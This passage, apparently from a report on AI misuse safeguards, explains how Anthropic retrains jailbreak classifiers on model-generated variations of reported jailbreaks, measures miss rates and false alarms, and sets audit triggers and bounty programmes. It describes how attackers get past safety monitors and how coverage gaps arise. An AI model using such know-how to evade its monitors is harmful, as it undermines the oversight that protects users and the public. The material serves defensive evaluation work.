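To get those examples quickly, Anthropic uses language models to write variations on a reported jailbreak, which it calls *jailbreak proliferation*. The company tested this on about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty programme. It split them by date, generated variations on the earlier half, trained a classifier on those variations and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%.

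Splitting by date is a fairer test than splitting at random, because a company also has to use past attacks to prepare for later ones. However, the participants wrote the later prompts without feedback from the retrained classifier, and some were probably still refining their earlier ideas. The result is good evidence that retraining stops attackers from continuing with the same techniques, but it doesn't show how long they would take to find others.

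According to Anthropic, producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, though deploying one can take days. The company expects most such adjustments to take 1 to 10 days in all. Attacks that expose a more basic weakness may need a new kind of defence, which could take weeks or months.

Anthropic also expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each one lasted five days before a fix, a limit of one day in ten would allow about seven such jailbreaks a year. So the estimate depends on both how often people publish new jailbreaks and how quickly the company fixes them.

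Retraining can also increase false alarms. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of harmless advanced biology questions that the classifier flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more harmless biology examples would probably correct this. Developers should therefore measure false alarms again after every repair, especially on harmless inputs that resemble the new attack, where an increase is most likely.

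They should also replay the older attacks and compare the results attack by attack. In the example, the monitor missed 100 of 2,500 test attacks. A retrained version might catch 26 of those but miss 30 that the original caught, which would raise the total only to 104. If most of those 30 share a pair of values, the repair has opened a new gap.

Once developers have trained the monitor on variations of a reported attack, its performance on that attack is no longer evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which AISI wrote with outside researchers, allows developers to train on red-team queries only to patch vulnerabilities, so that the safeguards don't become fitted to one team's methods. The next version of the coverage claim needs results from attacks that weren't used to make the patch.

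### When to audit again

A coverage claim can go out of date even if nobody changes the monitor. Anthropic committed to reassessing its safeguards at least once a year, and before releasing a substantially different model, putting a model into a new product or offering a new form of access, such as letting customers fine-tune it. If the company learns of a change that could seriously weaken its case, it must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also lists outside events as reasons for new tests, such as the release of software that lets a model act as an agent, or the discovery of new ways around safeguards.

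For the six-factor example, the main triggers could be:

| Change | Why the old claim may fail | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | A probe's inputs change, and the model may understand disguises that its predecessor could not | Probe training and all miss rates |
| New tool | The assistant can take harmful actions as well as write harmful text | The factor list, then the full audit |
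| New channel, such as email | The list gains 23 pairs, none of them in the data | Coverage, generation, and tests of the new pairs |
| New threshold | The monitor flags a different share of attacks | Miss rates and false alarms |
| New policy | Some labels are now wrong | Labels, training and testing |

The claim can also include a numerical trigger for a new audit. If the missing mass is 3%, about three of the next 100 recorded attacks should use a new technique, and there is only about a 1% chance that eight or more will. The company could therefore commit to a new audit if the count reaches eight. This trigger would sometimes cause an unnecessary audit, because the true missing mass could be as high as 5%, which would raise the chance of reaching eight to about 13%.

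This trigger relies on recorded attacks, so attacks that the monitor misses and nobody reports can't set it off. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends a continuous source of evidence after release, such as a permanent bounty programme. Anthropic's programme paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and the company also hired firms to watch for them on black markets. If jailbreaks sell for more than the bounty, finders have less reason to report them, and a lack of reports becomes weaker evidence of coverage.

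### Anthropic's pause in releasing new models

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

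This decision is separate from the training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to make them harder to steal and improve their alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, including safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

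The release pause shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost because its monitor isn't good enough. But the passage Johnson quotes doesn't specify the standard, so outsiders can't use the passage to judge when the classifiers have met it. A coverage claim could state a standard in advance. For instance, the company might require a miss rate below 2% for every pair it rates at level 3 or 4, with false alarms held at 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 150 independent attacks containing each pair, with no misses. One attack contains 15 pairs, so the same attacks could count towards several of these tests.

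The 2% is arbitrary unless the company can connect it to the risk of harm. The safety case from AISI and its collaborators suggests how. Red teams estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then uses a risk model to estimate how many people would give up before succeeding and how much harm the rest could do, and compares the result with a limit set beforehand. Several inputs to the model are experts' judgements, so an auditor should check whether reasonable changes to them would reverse the decision.

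A company has a financial reason to be lenient when it writes the factor list, sets the limit and decides whether it has met the limit. AISI therefore recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making testing and auditing a legal requirement. Anthropic has already given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what its employees have. These evaluators could check a coverage claim against the training data and the monitor itself, which readers of a published summary cannot do.
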